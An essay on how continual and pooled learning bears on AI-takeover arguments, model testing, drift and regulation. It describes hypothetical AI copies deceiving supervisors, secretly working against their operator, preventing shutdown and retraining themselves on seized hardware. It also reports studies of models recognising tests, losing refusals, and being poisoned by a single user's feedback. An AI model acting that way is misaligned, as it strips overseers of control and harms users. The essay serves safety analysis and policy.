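According to one argument about AI risk, AI systems about as capable as skilled people could overpower humanity because there would be so many of them, acting together. The argument would be stronger if copies also pooled what they learned.

### The argument and its premises

Holden Karnofsky set out a well-known version in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. With pooled learning added, it runs like this:

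1. AI systems can do nearly any job that a skilled person can do from a computer.
2. Whoever controls such a system can run a huge number of copies, which may work faster than people.
3. **Whatever one copy learns at work soon reaches all the others.**
4. The copies come to pursue a goal that people would oppose, and they work on it together.
5. Together they can gain enough money, computing power and human help to prevent people from shutting them down.

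It follows that the copies could defeat humanity even if none of them is smarter than the best people.

Only premise 3 depends on pooling, and Karnofsky doesn't use that premise. He compares the copies to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who attack over the internet. He assumes premise 4 to show what would follow from it.

Premise 2 is plausible because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. Dividing the computation used in training by what one copy uses in a year gives the number of copies that the same chips could run for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million for a human-level system built around 2036, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Two figures given earlier, 10²⁷ calculations for a training run and 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, lead to a smaller number. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the result is

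10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ × 50 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.6 million copies

That is still far more workers than any AI company employs. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, questions whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year or find uses for them all. But it says his conclusion doesn't depend on such large numbers.

### What remains without pooled learning

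Without premise 3, the copies would still have every skill the developer trained into the model. If the model can find security holes, all 1.6 million copies can do so from the first day. They can also send each other text much faster than people can read it.

Copies with the same weights also have the same tendencies. If training has left one copy willing to deceive its supervisors in some situation, the others would probably do so in the same situation without any persuasion. This supports premise 4 even if the copies learn nothing after release.

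The copies would lose the ability to adapt quickly as a group. Suppose some of them are secretly working against the company that runs them, and the company changes its security procedures. If one copy finds out what has changed, it can tell the others in a short note. But if it has slowly learned how to win the trust of a suspicious manager, a note would probably convey much less. The bank's customer-service agents often failed at a task even with a useful note about it. People can also read notes, so every lesson the copies share in writing gives people a chance to catch them.

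### Is the loss decisive?

The argument that continual learning is decisive starts from how long a takeover might last. In Karnofsky's account, the copies recruit human allies, earn money, acquire their own servers and develop weapons. People would keep changing their defences throughout. Copies with fixed weights would have to keep everything new in notes, while the people opposing them could learn as they normally do.

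The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that notes could be enough for new work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) quotes his example of what humans have learned since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them. Byrnes believes that language models can't do this at all, but he thinks that if they could, they would have to keep updating their weights, because a model can't learn centuries of new ideas from a context window. If a takeover required new science of that kind, copies with fixed weights would get stuck.

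People would also learn more from failed attempts than the copies would. A company that caught one copy could warn every other company the same day. The other copies would learn nothing from the failure unless somebody told them or a later training run included reports of it.

A takeover might not need new science, however. Most of the steps in Karnofsky's account use familiar skills such as persuasion, trading and hacking. Models with fixed weights also solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, so they can produce new knowledge, at least when a proof shows whether they are right.

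The copies might also be able to restore premise 3 themselves. If they can do nearly any computer job, they can do AI research. Once they controlled a data centre and a copy of their own weights, they could train a new version on records of everything they had done, much as Cursor retrains Composer.

The loss therefore matters most at the beginning, when people still control the machines the copies run on and the copies can't easily start a training run unnoticed. It would make a slow takeover against alert opponents considerably harder, but would have little effect on a fast one that relied on skills learned in training. Without premise 3 the argument is weaker but still stands. Anyone who rejects the conclusion needs another reason, such as doubting that the copies would ever share a hostile goal.

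Learning without pooling might even make copies less likely to share a goal. Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that AI minds will become more diverse once they learn from different experiences. Copies that had each spent a year at a different firm might no longer have the same goals, whereas regular pooling would keep them alike.

### Copies that learn every job

Patel described what could happen if premise 3 were true in his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. An intelligence explosion usually means that AI improves AI software, which then makes further improvements, all inside a laboratory. In Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", the improvement comes from ordinary work:

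1. A company releases an AI that learns on the job as a person does.
2. Copies take jobs throughout the economy, and each gets better at its own.
3. The company combines what they have learned, so that one model knows every job.
4. All the copies start work again with that knowledge.

Patel thinks such an AI could soon be superintelligent for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms further. Suppose 1,000 copies work in each of 1,000 occupations. In one year they would gain a million years of experience, equal to 25,000 careers of 40 years each. No person has been an accountant, a customs officer and a chip engineer, so the combined model might find things that no person could. The copies would then be smarter than people, and the argument would be about superintelligence.

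In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt objected that this might not happen quickly if efficient learning takes a lot of computation. His comparison of training runs with a human lifetime implies that models must either learn less from each example than people do or use more computation on it.

If learning from an hour of work took nine times as much computation as doing the work, a company with enough chips for 1.6 million copies that don't learn could run only 160,000 that do. The company would need less computation if it processed each lesson once and gave the result to every copy, but it would first have to overcome the obstacles to merging. Greenblatt's objection is a good reason to expect a slower explosion than Patel describes, but it doesn't rule out an explosion.

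Patel also expects learning during use to change how companies release models. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a company that delayed a release by four months would miss four months of experience while its rivals' models kept learning. Companies would have a strong reason to release models earlier, which could mean less testing.

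### Testing a model that keeps changing

Testing before release would also be less informative, because the model would keep learning and the results would no longer describe the version in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines how its coding assistant might change over six months of learning from users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users often object when it refuses a request, and most of them are honest, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise questions that sound like a test and answer those more carefully.

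In the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) adds that current tests cost too much to repeat constantly, and that a model may adapt to repeated tests. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

Some checks are quick enough to run often. Chan suggests changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes. An accounting model should book the ten laptops the same way whether the invoice arrives on Monday or Friday. This works even after the firm changes its threshold, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. But it misses any fault that affects both answers equally.

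Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system develops instead of testing a single version. Before release, testers would let copies learn from many simulated users, some of them hostile, and would pause at intervals to measure what the copies were able and inclined to do. The results would help train a monitor to predict how a copy's behaviour will change in real use.

Some systems may turn out to be impossible to predict. Tiny differences in experience could lead to very different behaviour, just as tiny differences in today's weather can lead to very different weather next month. A rare series of experiences could also produce behaviour that no simulation had revealed. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend that systems stop learning, or return to an earlier state, when the monitor can no longer predict them.

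### Drift without an attacker

Experiments have found that models can become less safe through ordinary learning. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics or programming and then measured 15 other behaviours, such as honesty and refusal of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning shifted these measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Roughly as many measures improved as got worse, but none of these changes was a goal of the training.

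Some drift is easy to miss. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it seemed no worse than a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who tested it only with reasoning on would have missed the change, and a customer who turned reasoning off to save money could have run into it.

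Notes can also cause drift without changing the weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from its own work for three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but 54.4% with the strategies in its context. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The strategies came from ordinary programming tasks, so they may simply have encouraged the agent to finish whatever it was asked to do.

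*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback. They completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, while assistants that couldn't make such changes completed 35.7%. The researchers also searched for tasks on which the revising assistants would fail. Across all the tasks tried in that search, the revising assistants behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts and the others in 833. The difference may be smaller in everyday use, because the search targeted the revising assistants' failures. In one case, an assistant built a tool that hid private details only when asked, when it should have hidden them by default.

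These failures are mostly careless behaviour, which is far from the shared hostile goal in premise 4. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests how values might change too. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and an agent that learns from similar rewards might too. An agent might also notice that two of its goals conflict, decide which matters more and save the decision. If copies share a memory, the decision reaches them all. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar effect on a small scale, in which rule-breaking strategies spread from one agent to others in a group.

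### When one user's input reaches every copy

Pooling also gives attackers a way to reach other people's copies. Today, someone who talks a chatbot into bad behaviour usually affects only that conversation, but if the model learned from every conversation and shared what it learned with every copy, one person could affect everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models with 7 billion weights, feedback from a single ordinary user could make the retrained model give false information to all its users.

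Averaging over many users should offer some protection, since one user's input is a tiny part of what a large service collects. The experiment used small training sets, so the attacker's share was far larger than it would be at a company like Cursor. But an attacker could open many accounts, and a developer that wanted its model to learn from rare cases would have to give unusual input more weight, which would also help attackers.

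Later training can remove much of the effect of planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that after instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Instruction training came last for those models, but a model that learns in use trains on users' input last unless the developer adds more safety training in every cycle.

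Developers could also filter the examples the model learns from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that leaves out examples with unusually large gradients, because these appear to do the most damage to safety training. Such a filter might also discard the surprising cases that the model could learn the most from.

### Faster corrections

A model with fixed weights can still be unsafe, because its faults persist along with its good behaviour, and every copy has the same faults until the developer releases a new version. If a model gives dangerous advice about one combination of medicines, it may give that advice to thousands of people for months. The developer can add an instruction or a filter in the meantime, but the tendency remains in the weights.

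Continual learning could correct a fault within hours of the first report, and pooling would spread the correction to every copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a possible benefit, but warns that a method that teaches job skills well may not teach good values equally well. The developer would also need to test the correction, because a hasty one could cause new problems.

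Notes make some of this easier, because a developer can delete a bad one. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest. Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read an agent's reasoning before the agent acted. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was inside a tool the agent had built, because the reasoning then looked harmless.

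### Should governments wait?

Patel concludes that locking in AI safety rules now would be a mistake. Many proposals require a developer to test a model after training and before release, but he expects that stage to stop being meaningful once a model learns every day. A law built around such a test could keep an outdated method in place. If governments want to evaluate models, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

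This is a good argument against a law that requires only one test, but a weaker one for having no law yet. Most models still keep the same weights between releases, so the results of a test before release still apply to the model people use. Waiting is also risky, because the first models that learn in use could reach the public before anyone had to retest them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning probably strengthens the case for policy.

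A law could require that a model be tested before release, at fixed intervals afterwards, and whenever it has changed by more than a set amount. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar limit on change, along with logs of what the model has learned and continuous access for regulators. Medicine offers a partial precedent, as researchers cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues have called for monitoring after approval and standard tests while a device is still learning.

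Scheduled inspections would not be enough on their own. A developer that retrained its model every five hours would produce more than 400 versions between quarterly inspections. Inspectors couldn't examine each one, so they would have to check whether the developer's automated tests were good enough and whether the developer could quickly restore an earlier version.

A legal limit on change would also have to name the behaviours that matter and set a limit for each. Kaplan found that harmful training made models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but that a single overall score would have missed the shift. A law that capped only the average change could have allowed those models.
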